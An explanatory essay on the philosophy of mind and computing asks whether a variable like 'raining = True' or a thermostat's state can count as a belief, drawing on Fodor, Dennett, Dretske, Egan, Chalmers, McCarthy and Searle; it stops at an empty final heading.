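# Whether a stored state in a computer can count as a belief

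## What belief, content and truth value mean

Computer programs store information about the world, and people describe that information in mental terms. For example, a program that controls a garden sprinkler might store the value True under the name "raining". When the sprinkler stays off, its owner might casually say that the system believes it is raining. Whether anything in the system does believe this depends on what a belief is. Philosophers of mind have developed several accounts of belief, mostly by thinking about people. These accounts differ about machines partly because they already differ about people.

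Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than everyday speakers do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023), Eric Schwitzgebel defines it as, roughly, the attitude someone has on taking something to be the case or regarding it as true. On this definition, someone can believe that there is a mug on the desk without reflecting on it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, warn against reading too much into the phrase "I believe that", which English speakers often use to signal either faith-like conviction or uncertainty. Neither is part of the meaning here. A belief can be true or false, and it normally guides what the believer infers and does. Many formal models replace yes-or-no belief with a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, so that someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of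 0.75. A program can store 0.75 as easily as True, so the choice between the two matters little here.

A believer takes a proposition to be true. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and sentences with the same meaning, such as "It is raining" and the German "Es regnet", express the same one. Belief is only one of the attitudes a person can have to a proposition. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Pia hopes that it will rain. Her neighbour might doubt it or dread it. So anyone who credits the sprinkler program with a belief claims both that something in the program concerns rain and that the program takes the rain to be real, rather than hoping for it or merely supposing it. The value True gives little support to the second claim, because a programmer could write the same line to record a sensor reading, set up a test, or switch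 on the rain in a video game.

The content of a state is what it represents as being the case, and so what would make it true or false. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a pattern of neural activity or bits. Different vehicles can carry the same content. For example, a program might record the same weather by storing True under "raining" or False under "dry". A vehicle's content can also vary between programs, since the same eight bits can stand for True in one, the number 1 in another and a very dark grey in a third.

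Mellor (1984) found the same gap in his own beliefs. "It's raining" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "it isn't that it's not the case that it isn't not raining", because the four negations cancel. Yet Mellor consciously believed the first without consciously believing the second, until he worked out that they were equivalent. On the classical view, which identifies a proposition with the circumstances that would make it true, he had two representations of one proposition. That view also implies that anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 automatically believes that the cosine of 0 is 1, since both claims are true in all possible circumstances. To avoid this consequence, many philosophers want a finer-grained notion of content, though the coarser one is mostly adequate for claims about the weather.

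A truth value is the status of a claim as true or false. Programmers also use the phrase for the data items True and False, which causes confusion. The True in the sprinkler's memory is a piece of data that stays the same until some operation changes it, while the truth value of the claim that it is raining depends on the weather. If the rain stops and nothing updates the program, the memory still holds True but the claim is false. Some claims may be neither definitely true nor definitely false. These have an indeterminate truth value, which is different from one that nobody knows.

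The variable could still be a belief even though it just sits in memory, because most human beliefs do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then tells his daughter while they watch a video about molluscs. When he tells her, the belief is occurrent, meaning at the front of his mind. In the days between, it is a standing, or dispositional, belief. If a stored value is not a belief, the reason must be what happens, or fails to happen, when there is an occasion to use it.

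Beliefs also differ from desires and commands in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire or command. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake that he cannot correct by editing the list. If the detective wrote "butter" for the margarine, the mistake is in the record. Nishi Shah and David Velleman go further and argue that to think of an attitude as a belief at all is to think of it as correct only if its content is true.

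Programs contain many states that are supposed to match the world and many that the program's output is supposed to match. The two kinds can look identical in memory. If a rain sensor sets "raining" to true when the sky is clear, the value is wrong. If a video game reads the same value to decide whether to draw rain and draws none, the fault is in the drawing.

### Three accounts of believing

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have a representation with that content stored and used in the right way. Its best-known defender is Jerry Fodor. In *Methodological Solipsism* (1980), reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design* (1981), Fodor takes a mental state to have two parts that vary independently: a representation, which settles what the thought is about, and the thinker's relation to it, which makes the state a case of thinking rather than of hoping or pretending.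 He also held that the representations are sentences in an inner "language of thought", built from parts that recombine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains, this would account for the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Philosophers describe a sentence with the right role, metaphorically, as being in the "belief box". Applying Fodor's view to "raining" requires some inference. He has no objection in principle to beliefs in a computer, and the variable does put a symbol in a memory location. But the symbol must also be available for any inference it bears on and for working out means to ends, and a value that only one line of code reads is available for neither. The name "raining" also has no parts to recombine. So Fodor would probably deny that the sprinkler has a belief, but he could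 accept that a richer program has one.

It is hard to tell how open the question is. In the same paper, Fodor discusses a program by Terry Winograd that arranged toy blocks and talked about them more or less in English, although no blocks existed. Fodor writes that "all its beliefs are false". He may have been speaking loosely, but he goes on to argue seriously that the falsity makes no difference to the machine, because a computation responds to the form of its symbols and not to whether they are true. Representationalists also have difficulty explaining human beliefs. People believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten and so on, but nobody stores all of these beliefs separately. The usual reply is that people store the belief that there are eight and can quickly derive the rest. But quickness is a matter of degree, so the line between what someone believes and what they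 could work out is blurred.

Dispositionalism defines belief by what someone is disposed to do, infer and (on some versions) feel, whatever their inner machinery. Suppose an alien of unknown construction settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines before anyone has looked inside his head. Older dispositionalists counted only outward behaviour, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1957 why that fails. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep rain off and would rather stay dry. Schwitzgebel, also a dispositionalist, does not define belief by behaviour alone. He includes other mental states in the description, along with private reactions such as feeling surprised or silently drawing a conclusion. On his account the variable hardly matters. The question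 is whether the whole system expects wet pavements, concludes that the washing will not dry, and would be surprised by a cloudless sky. The sprinkler program only keeps the sprinklers off and does none of these things, so on this account it does not have the belief. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) argues that these changes do not save dispositionalism. It also rejects the view's supposed advantage in cases of in-between belief, where a person has only some of the relevant dispositions.

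Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief when its behaviour is well predicted by treating it as rational and ascribing that belief. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people predict alarm clocks. In the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires. Dennett counts a system as a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and the system believes a particular proposition if that belief appears in the most predictive interpretation. He saw that, under this definition, everything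 might count as a believer. Even a lectern could be treated as an agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because treating it as an agent yields no prediction that people did not already have. The same applies to a ten-line sprinkler program, since anyone who has read the code knows what it will do. At most, the program has beliefs in the degenerate sense in which Dennett playfully allows a thermostat a few.

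An obvious worry about this test is that it seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer has no need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, and sufficiently brilliant Martians might have no need to ascribe them to a stockbroker. Dennett answers that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. Martians who foresaw every movement of the broker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares would still miss a real pattern, because countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. This answer works well for brokers but less well for the sprinkler, because its behavior has very little pattern of this kind.

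### Four questions for any stored state

Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, separates two things that people convey when they ascribe a belief. The state plays a certain causal role between perception, inference and action, and this makes it a belief. It also has a content, which settles which belief it is. With direction of fit added, this gives four questions to put to any candidate:

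1. Is there a state with a content?
2. What fixes that content?
3. Can the state be wrong?
4. Does it combine with other states to guide inference and action?

On Fred Dretske's account, a state can have content and be true or false without being a belief. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward toward magnetic north, so the bacteria swim into deeper water, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Dretske holds that an organism represents that something is so when one of its parts is in a certain state and has the function of entering that state only if the thing is so. By this standard the magnets represent where the safe water is, and they would represent it wrongly if a stray magnetic field pointed them at the surface. Dretske still denies that the bacteria have full-fledged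 beliefs, because they lack associative learning and a rich, connected set of such states to guide behaviour. He regards the exact point at which belief begins as a matter of terminology.

A state's function might fix its content, but the people who use the state might fix it instead. Perhaps "raining" is about rain only because a programmer chose an English word and reads it that way, in which case the content is derived. The claim that causal role fixes content also needs an argument. On accounts like Dretske's, two states in different systems could have the same causes and effects but differ in content because evolution or learning shaped them for different functions.

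Mandelbaum and Ballarini illustrate the usual role of a belief with the belief that it is raining. Evidence such as the sight of rain typically produces it. The person treats it as true whenever it is relevant to their reasoning, and it leads them to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were raining. Stich left open whether anything, in people or elsewhere, fits the everyday notion of belief. If nothing does, the variable is not a belief, but its programmer has no beliefs either.

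### What a language model is

Earlier writers tended to allow thermostats and chess computers beliefs only on a strongly dispositionalist account or in a borrowed sense. Mandelbaum and Ballarini think that large language models give reason to reconsider this. A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of simple calculations and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts them over a vast amount of text to improve the predictions, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The activations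 are the temporary numbers that the network computes from a particular input on the way to its output. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text, and it changes the weights again. Developers use it, for example, to turn a general text predictor into a chatbot. None of these numbers is labelled "raining", so if a model has a state with that content, researchers have to look for it in the weights and activations or infer it from what the model writes.

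## A variable set to "raining = True"

In the sprinkler program, anyone can find the state because a programmer labelled it. The line that sets it might read `raining = True`. This line is an instruction to the computer, which programmers call an assignment, though it looks like a statement about the weather. The computer first works out the value to the right of the equals sign, which here is True. It then stores that value in the place in memory that goes with the name on the left, setting one up if there is none and replacing any earlier value.

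A program's memory is in effect a function from names to values: it pairs each name with exactly one value at a time. Suppose it pairs "raining" with False, "valve_open" with True and "x" with 4. The assignment "raining = True" changes the value paired with "raining" to True and leaves the other two pairs unchanged. *Library PLF.IMP*, a textbook chapter on a small teaching language, defines a program's state this way. For simplicity, the definition gives every possible name a value, which is 0 by default. If 0 stands for False, a variable called "raining" would hold False before any code mentioned it.

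The line `x = x + 1` clearly shows the difference between an instruction and a statement. As an instruction, it makes the computer add 1 to the value of x and store the result, so if x holds 4, it becomes 5. As an equation, it is false for every number in ordinary arithmetic, since subtracting x from both sides leaves 0 = 1. In computer arithmetic, however, it can have a solution. Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) describes several ways to handle a sum that is too large to store, one of which is to return the largest number available. On a toy computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, this makes 3 + 1 equal 3, so x = 3 solves the equation.

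The line `raining = True` is an instruction that the computer either carries out or fails to carry out, not an equation that could be false. It has the direction of fit of a command, because memory changes to match the line. To be a belief, the stored value also has to match the weather, and nothing in the line makes it do that.

### What a proof about the program covers

Hoare wanted programmers to be able to prove that their programs work, instead of trying them out on a few cases and hoping. His method needed a rule for assignment. In today's notation it is:

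`{P[E/x]} x := E {P}`

The sign := means assignment, not mathematical equality. E is an expression such as x + 1, and P is any claim about x. P[E/x] is P with every x replaced by E. If the claim in the first pair of braces holds before the assignment, the claim in the last pair holds after it. The rule works because the assignment gives x the value E had beforehand, so whatever is true of x afterwards must already have been true of E.

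*Hoare Logic, Part I*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, gives the example of a programmer who wants x to be at most 5 after `x := x + 1` runs. Replacing x with x + 1 in the claim x ≤ 5 gives x + 1 ≤ 5, so x must be at most 4 at the start.

The same rule applies to the sprinkler. To prove that "raining" holds True after `raining := True`, the programmer replaces the variable in that claim with True. The result is True = True, which is true whatever the memory contains, so the proof works even when it isn't raining. If the programmer also wants to prove that it is raining outside, the substitution changes only the part of the claim that mentions the variable, so the programmer has to assume that it is raining outside in order to prove it.

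Hoare designed his logic for claims about the values of variables, so this is not a defect in it. Software Foundations describes the logic as the core of many tools for checking real software. Hoare's worked proof concerns a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It establishes that x = r + y × q when the program ends, with the remainder r smaller than y. If x is 17 and y is 6, the quotient q is 2 and r is 5. The proof is the same whether the program is dividing 17 eggs into boxes of six or 17 children into teams of six.

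A program can therefore be correct in Hoare's sense while its model of the world is wrong. William Rapaport, in *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (2015), recalls watching a demonstration in which a program directed a robot to stack blocks. One block was out of position, and the robot failed to pick it up. The program carried on "perfectly" because its model of the world was based on the assumption that every action had succeeded.

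### Renaming the variable

If neither the assignment nor the proof connects the variable with rain, the obvious remaining connection is its name. The AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized relying on such names in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". According to a summary by Jocelyn Ireson-Paine under the same title, McDermott ridiculed three kinds of sloppy thinking in his field and admitted to all three himself. One was the use of "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name that reminds the programmer what a piece of code is for, and it is wishful when the code does much less than the name suggests. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since revived the phrase for a fallacy she still finds in thinking about AI, according to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

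McDermott thought that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. In his view, the researcher should call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. McDermott applied the same test to stored facts. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences, describes his case of a program that records that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is called G1073, the program has recorded that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive. The essay then extends the test to every suggestive English name in a program at once.

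The sprinkler program might look like this:

```
raining = True
if raining:
    close_valve()
```

After renaming, it looks like this:

```
G0034 = True
if G0034:
    G0035()
```

The computer does exactly what it did before, but a reader can learn only that an item has two possible values and that one of them triggers some procedure. Even if the reader can see the valve, G0034 might record that it is raining, that the soil is wet, that the owner is away or that the council has banned sprinklers.

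The test doesn't show that a state without a meaningful name has no content, since nobody's brain contains English labels either. McDermott was demanding evidence of content. If G0034 is about rain, something other than its name must make it so, and these three lines contain nothing else that could.

### A war and a game of chess

Fodor argued in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978) that more than one subject matter could fit a program, even one in which thousands of renamed variables interact in complicated ways. He credited his example to the philosopher Georges Rey. As Rapaport reports it, one computer simulates the Six Day War of 1967 and another simulates a game of chess, yet what happens inside them is "identical, step by step". One user reads a change in memory as the loss of a tank battalion, and the other reads the same change as the capture of a bishop.

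Fodor was arguing against procedural semantics, the idea that the meaning of a word or sentence consists in the procedures a machine runs when it processes it. If the same procedures can serve a war and a chess game, they cannot settle which of the two the machine's symbols are about. According to Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, one of Fodor's targets, accused him of attacking straw men and defended the charge well. Dennett also complains that Fodor took remarkably little interest in the details of actual programs. These are fair criticisms of Fodor as a reader of AI research, but his example is still a problem for anyone who thinks that a machine's internal processing alone determines what its symbols are about.

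A better objection is that a realistic war simulation and a realistic chess program would have very different structures, so no single program could be both. This is probably true, so a complex program rules out many readings that a three-line program allows, but it still leaves more than one. Rapaport mentions a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that, after a few modifications, also solves Sudoku puzzles. He also tells a story about the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists puzzling over the structure of a molecule. De Bruijn thought they were discussing lattices, a topic in abstract algebra, because everything they said made sense on that reading. He told them the solution in terms of lattices, and they understood it in terms of chemistry.

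In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Paul Schweizer describes a machine that takes two symbols, each 0 or 1, and prints 0 if both are 0 and 1 otherwise. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the machine computes "or", because its output is true when at least one input is. If 0 means true and 1 means false instead, the same machine computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are. Schweizer concludes that there is no fact about what the symbols mean apart from the convention people adopt for reading them. Reading the bit in the sprinkler's memory as a report of rain therefore requires two conventions, one that connects the variable's name with rain and another that makes this bit pattern mean true.

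### Whether a stone could run the program

All of this assumes that the computer is really running the sprinkler program. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle questioned that assumption, and Schweizer summarises their arguments elsewhere. Putnam offered a proof that one can interpret any open physical system as any finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Searle claimed that virtually any physical system can be seen as following virtually any program. Schweizer lists hurricanes, the human digestive system and a lecture stand among the things that would then count as running programs.

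The core of Putnam's argument is that a stone can be described as going through the same states as a computer. Suppose the variable "raining" holds True, False, True and False in four successive minutes, while a stone warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states. Let "True" mean being in the first or third of those states, and "False" mean being in the second or fourth. The stone has then gone through the same sequence as the variable. With a long enough list of such definitions, it could match any sequence. If this were enough for running a program, the computer would be running the sprinkler program, but so would the stone.

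David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the stone matches only what the program actually did. To run a program, a system must also be built so that it would have followed the program if its state or input had been different. If the controller's variable had held False in the third minute, the valve would have been open. Nothing comparable is true of the stone, because the definitions cover only the states it actually passed through.

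Chalmers found that this condition was still a little too weak. An object with a reliable internal clock and a dial with different settings would meet it for any automaton that takes no input. He therefore added the requirement that each part of a program's state, such as each variable, must correspond to a distinct part of the physical system, with the right causal connections between those parts. If the program is at all complex, hardly any objects will meet this requirement by accident.

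This reply succeeds against the stone. It shows that, whatever anyone thinks of the sprinkler controller, one of its parts has two states and the valve depends on which state that part is in. It doesn't show that the part is about rain. A war simulation and a chess game of Fodor's kind would behave the same way on the actual inputs and on any others, though one is about war and the other about chess. Chalmers did not intend his reply to settle content, since his definition of running a program doesn't mention it.

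Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room argument of 1980. He imagined carrying out by hand the steps of a program meant to understand Chinese, while not understanding a word of the language himself. He concluded that formal rules for handling symbols do not by themselves guarantee that the symbols mean anything to whatever follows the rules. Many philosophers disagree with him about the room. Rapaport, for example, thinks Searle would understand Chinese without knowing that he did. But someone who disagrees with Searle about a program that converses in Chinese can still accept that the rules of a three-line program do not make it about rain.

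### Egan's adder

An account of computation should have a place for what people use programs for. Frances Egan provides one in *How to think about mental content* (2013) by distinguishing two kinds of content. She starts with a device that adds. Someone can pair its physical states with numbers so that whenever the device enters the state for n and then the state for m, this causes it to enter the state for n + m. These numbers are its mathematical content. Whether they count sheep or money is a separate question, and the device is an adder either way.

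Egan's main examples come from research on the brain. David Marr's theory of vision includes a filter that calculates how sharply brightness changes from place to place in an image. The theory identifies the filter by the mathematical function it computes, and the same filter could be used for hearing if it were connected to the ears. Its states represent light and the edges of objects only because they help an animal see. Egan calls what the states represent in this way their cognitive content. She treats it as a gloss that researchers add to the mathematical theory to show how the mechanism performs a task that people already care about.

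To show how much the gloss depends on its audience, she imagines an identical mechanism on a planet where light behaves differently, so the mechanism responds to shadows instead of edges. A textbook author who wants to sell on both planets says that it represents "edgedows", a category that covers both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers there wanted to know how they see edges.

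Under Egan's distinction, the sprinkler program's variable has one of two values as its mathematical content, and the program takes that value as input to a very simple function. The variable has no content about rain until someone specifies a task for which rain matters and the program uses the variable to perform it. Mistakes also depend on the task. In poor light, Marr's filter may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge. It is then computing the same function as usual, and it misrepresents the shadow as an edge only relative to the task of seeing what is where.

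Egan says that computational states have their mathematical content essentially, so a state with different mathematical content would be a different computational state. This seems too strong. Schweizer's machine computes "or" on one reading and "and" on the other. Rapaport shows the same problem with numbers, using Michael Rescorla's example of a machine that doubles the number of strokes on a tape. If n strokes stand for the number n, the machine computes 2n. Some textbooks instead use n + 1 strokes for n, so that they can write zero as a single stroke, and on that convention the same machine computes 2n + 1. Egan concedes that even mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale, since it lets theorists describe a device with functions they already understand. That concession may be all her account needs, but it makes the two kinds of content more alike than she suggests.

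The underlying dispute is about whether computation involves representation at all. Fodor's slogan was that there is no computation without representation. Mark Sprevak defends a version of this view by arguing that nobody can tell which truth function a machine like Schweizer's computes unless they interpret its symbols. Schweizer agrees, but denies that computation therefore requires representation. He thinks the computation is the procedure for handling the symbols, and what they stand for is a separate matter. He points to simple machines that check whether a string of symbols obeys the rules of a formal grammar, a task in which the symbols need not stand for anything. Egan's view is somewhere in between, because she thinks that describing a device as computing a mathematical function already treats its inputs and outputs as representing numbers or other mathematical objects.

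Rapaport leaves the dispute open, but he draws on work by Gualtiero Piccinini and sensibly separates two questions that the dispute often confuses. The first is which machine this is, which has one answer, given by its instructions. The second is what the machine does, which has one answer in terms of symbols and another for every way of interpreting them. Who is right about the word "computation" matters little for the sprinkler, because even on Fodor's view something other than the program's steps has to determine what a symbol represents.

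### Adding a sensor and an awning

So far the variable has had no connection to the weather, because a programmer typed in its value. Suppose the owner now installs a rain sensor and a motorised awning over the terrace. Every minute, the sensor's software sets "raining" to True if enough water has landed on a small plate, and to False if not. The awning controller reads the variable and rolls the awning out when the value is True.

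This changes the result of McDermott's test. A visitor who knew the variable only as G0034 could watch its value change as showers came and went, see the awning move in response, and work out that the variable had to do with rain. There is now a much better case that the state has content about the weather, which was the first of the four questions to ask about any candidate for belief. Nobody could use Putnam's stone to find out whether it was raining, so the same case can't be made for it.

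The answer to the second question, what fixes the content, also changes. The programmer's choice of an English word no longer matters. The candidates are now the causal link from rain to the variable, the controller's use of that variable, and the purpose for which someone put the parts together. On Egan's account, the use is crucial, and a reliable link with rain would not be enough without it. The owner's purposes are still involved, however, because someone bought the awning to keep the terrace dry. The content may therefore still be derived, though less obviously than before.

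The third question was whether the state can be wrong. When the programmer typed in True on a sunny day, the value was wrong only for someone relying on the variable's name. Now suppose a child splashes the plate with a garden hose. The variable changes to True and the awning rolls out over a dry terrace. Judged by the job of sheltering the terrace from rain, this is a mistake whatever the variable is called. But someone could insist that the variable only ever recorded water on the plate, in which case it was right. Philosophers have offered several theories of content to settle such disputes.

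The fourth question was whether the state combines with others to guide inference and action, and here the improvement is slight. The variable guides only one action, and does so without any inference. The owner could add a second variable, "windy", and have the awning stay in when both are True, since a gale might tear it. The two values would then jointly determine what happens, but only because someone wrote code for that combination. If there were washing outside, the controller would do nothing about it until someone wrote code for that too, whereas a person who believes that it is raining can work out for themselves that the washing is getting wet.

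## A thermostat with three beliefs

The awning controller has a sensor, a stored value and one action it can take in response. A thermostat has about as much, and John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held that thermostats have beliefs. According to Searle's 1983 account, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he once asked McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named three: it's too hot, it's too cold and it's just right. Searle thought this a wonderful example of exaggeration. McCarthy meant it, though partly to provoke, and had already worked out the details of his view.

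McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes only three beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, about its own beliefs, or even about whether the heat is on. At the chosen temperature, the heat could be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too hot, and the thermostat would believe the room is OK either way.

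### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy calls an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. He admits that ascribing beliefs is "unnecessary for the study of thermostats", which people understand without it, but he maintains that it is legitimate. He discusses such a trivial case mainly because it shows clearly what ascribing a belief involves. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, compares the thermostat to the number one, with a stone corresponding to zero. A number system needs a one, even though people who only ever dealt with single objects would not bother with numbers.

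Ascribing beliefs to a machine is more useful when people know less about it. Suppose a computer with many users refuses to run someone's program. He might guess that the system believes he doesn't want to run it, has just run it, or has used up his quota. McCarthy points out that people can often test such guesses while knowing little about how the system works. Even someone with the complete code may not be able to observe the system's current state, and a simulation could be a billion times too slow.

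His definition of "legitimate" is harder to apply than it looks, because ascribing a belief to a machine may express only some of the information it would express about a person. If a host says that a guest believes the room is too cold, the other guests learn that she might ask for a blanket, move away from the window or refuse ice cream. If the host says the same of the thermostat, they learn only what it will do to the heating, and someone has to decide whether that is enough to make the ascription legitimate.

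### How to judge a scheme of beliefs

McCarthy writes B(s,p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, B(s, "The room is too cold") is true if the thermostat registers 19 degrees or less in state s. The observer chooses the language of the sentences for convenience. McCarthy ascribes beliefs to dogs and corporations in the same way, without assuming that they have English sentences inside them.

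Anyone can invent a scheme for ascribing beliefs to a machine, including a silly one on which a cold thermostat believes that Napoleon won at Waterloo. McCarthy doubts that a single formula could state what every possible machine believes in every possible world. He therefore proposes what he calls a second-order definition, which is a way to evaluate whole schemes. He writes β(W,M,B) for the claim that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. A good scheme ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not they are true.

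More than one scheme may be good, so McCarthy says that a machine believes p only if all the reasonably good schemes ascribe that belief to it. He mentions a second scheme for the thermostat, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. This scheme is better for anyone worried about errors in the thermometer. Under it, a thermostat in a room at 17 degrees believes that the temperature is 17 degrees and that it should be 20, which obviously implies that the room is too cold. If both schemes are good, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, because both ascribe that belief to it. It does not count as believing that the temperature is 17 degrees, because only the second scheme includes that belief.

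McCarthy doesn't expect good schemes for ascribing beliefs to differ radically. He compares choosing a scheme to solving a cipher, where the solver guesses how the cipher works and checks whether the guess produces a plausible message. Two different solutions almost never both work unless the text is very short. The comparison suggests that good schemes for people will be similar, because people provide so much behavior to interpret, but a thermostat does so little that very different schemes might fit it.

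His criteria for a good scheme include the following five:

| Criterion | What McCarthy wants from the scheme | How the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | If the machine has some beliefs, it also has beliefs that obviously follow from them | Poorly, since it does no reasoning |
| Reasonable change | New beliefs come from old ones, from messages or from observation, and do not change too fast | Well, since its beliefs come from observing the temperature |
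| Consistency | The beliefs contradict each other as little as possible | Well, since it has only one at a time |
| Rational action | The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | Fairly well |
| Economy | The scheme has no more beliefs than it needs to account for what the machine does | Well, since three are enough |

Two more criteria cover machines that make assertions and machines that have beliefs about themselves. The thermostat does neither.

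Meeting some of these criteria shows little. The thermostat's beliefs are consistent because it never has two of them together, not because they are independent of one another, as McCarthy says. They aren't independent, since a room that is too cold cannot also be too hot. The case for rational action is also incomplete. A rational agent that turns on the heat in a cold room must believe that heat will warm the room, just as Chisholm's umbrella carrier must believe that umbrellas keep rain off. McCarthy's scheme leaves this belief out. Adding it would make the thermostat more rational, but the belief would never change and would add no new predictions, so the economy criterion counts against including it.

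Economy also ensures that stones get no beliefs, but it only compares one scheme of beliefs with another. A wiring diagram explains everything the thermostat does without mentioning belief, and nothing in the list tests whether the diagram would be a better explanation. McCarthy's argument for belief here is that the same three beliefs would fit thermostats with very different wiring diagrams, such as one that measures temperature with a bending metal strip and one that uses a chip.

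### A stuck valve and a cut wire

McCarthy once used this kind of diagnosis in his own house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and another controlled when the furnace heated the water. One day it was too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck.

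The story shows that talking about a system's beliefs can help people find a fault, even when no belief turns out to be false. It also shows how few beliefs the system had. McCarthy saw no reason to say it knew that it couldn't stop the water, since it neither reported the failure nor adapted to it. McCarthy himself adapted by switching everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system was physically capable of doing the same, but it had no state that would have led it to do so.

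He then imagines a thermostat after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this might help someone repair it. His "excuse" is that our language lets us describe the device both as a broken temperature control system and as a collection of parts. This seems reasonable for repair work, but it makes the ascription depend on what people built the device to do. The thermostat's state no longer guides any action, so it fails the fourth question about candidates for belief even more clearly than before.

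McCarthy says the thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "is a part of our language, not its". "The room is too cold" and "The room is too hot" share the words "the room is too", but the thermostat's two states need not share any part that stands for the room. Fodor requires representations with parts that recombine, so on his view this would count heavily against calling the states beliefs, but McCarthy has no such requirement.

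### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) says that any study of the mind starts from the premise that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. He thinks any theory that implies otherwise is false. He admits that he asserts this without argument, but he also gives a reason to worry about McCarthy's view. A science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and if thermostats have beliefs, "the mind is everywhere".

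Searle asks readers to consider what it would take for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Such beliefs would need propositional content and direction of fit, and they could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He suggests that people talk about tools as if they had minds because tools are extensions of human purposes. In his view, a door "knows" when to open only metaphorically.

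McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replies that Searle has misunderstood him. He never said that all machines have beliefs, and he excludes telephones, light switches and calculators. Complexity is not his criterion either. He noted in his 1979 paper that cars are more complex than thermostats but that it is hard to find beliefs to ascribe to them. He also wants to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, so he refuses to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". If people first defined a mind by most of the qualities humans have, they would conclude that machines had no minds, and would lose the help of everyday psychology in understanding them.

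McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time, which is a good answer to the complaint that the mind is everywhere. He can say that a thermostat has three beliefs but no reasoning, no beliefs about beliefs, and neither love nor hate, which explains in detail how it differs from a person. Much of Searle's list is also unnecessary for belief, since most people's belief that Paris is in France is neither nervous nor superstitious. But ascribing qualities one at a time assumes that a system can have one without the others. Perhaps a system can have beliefs without humour, but it is much less clear that it can have beliefs without inference, because a large part of what a belief does is combine with other beliefs to produce new ones.

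### Dennett's improved thermostat

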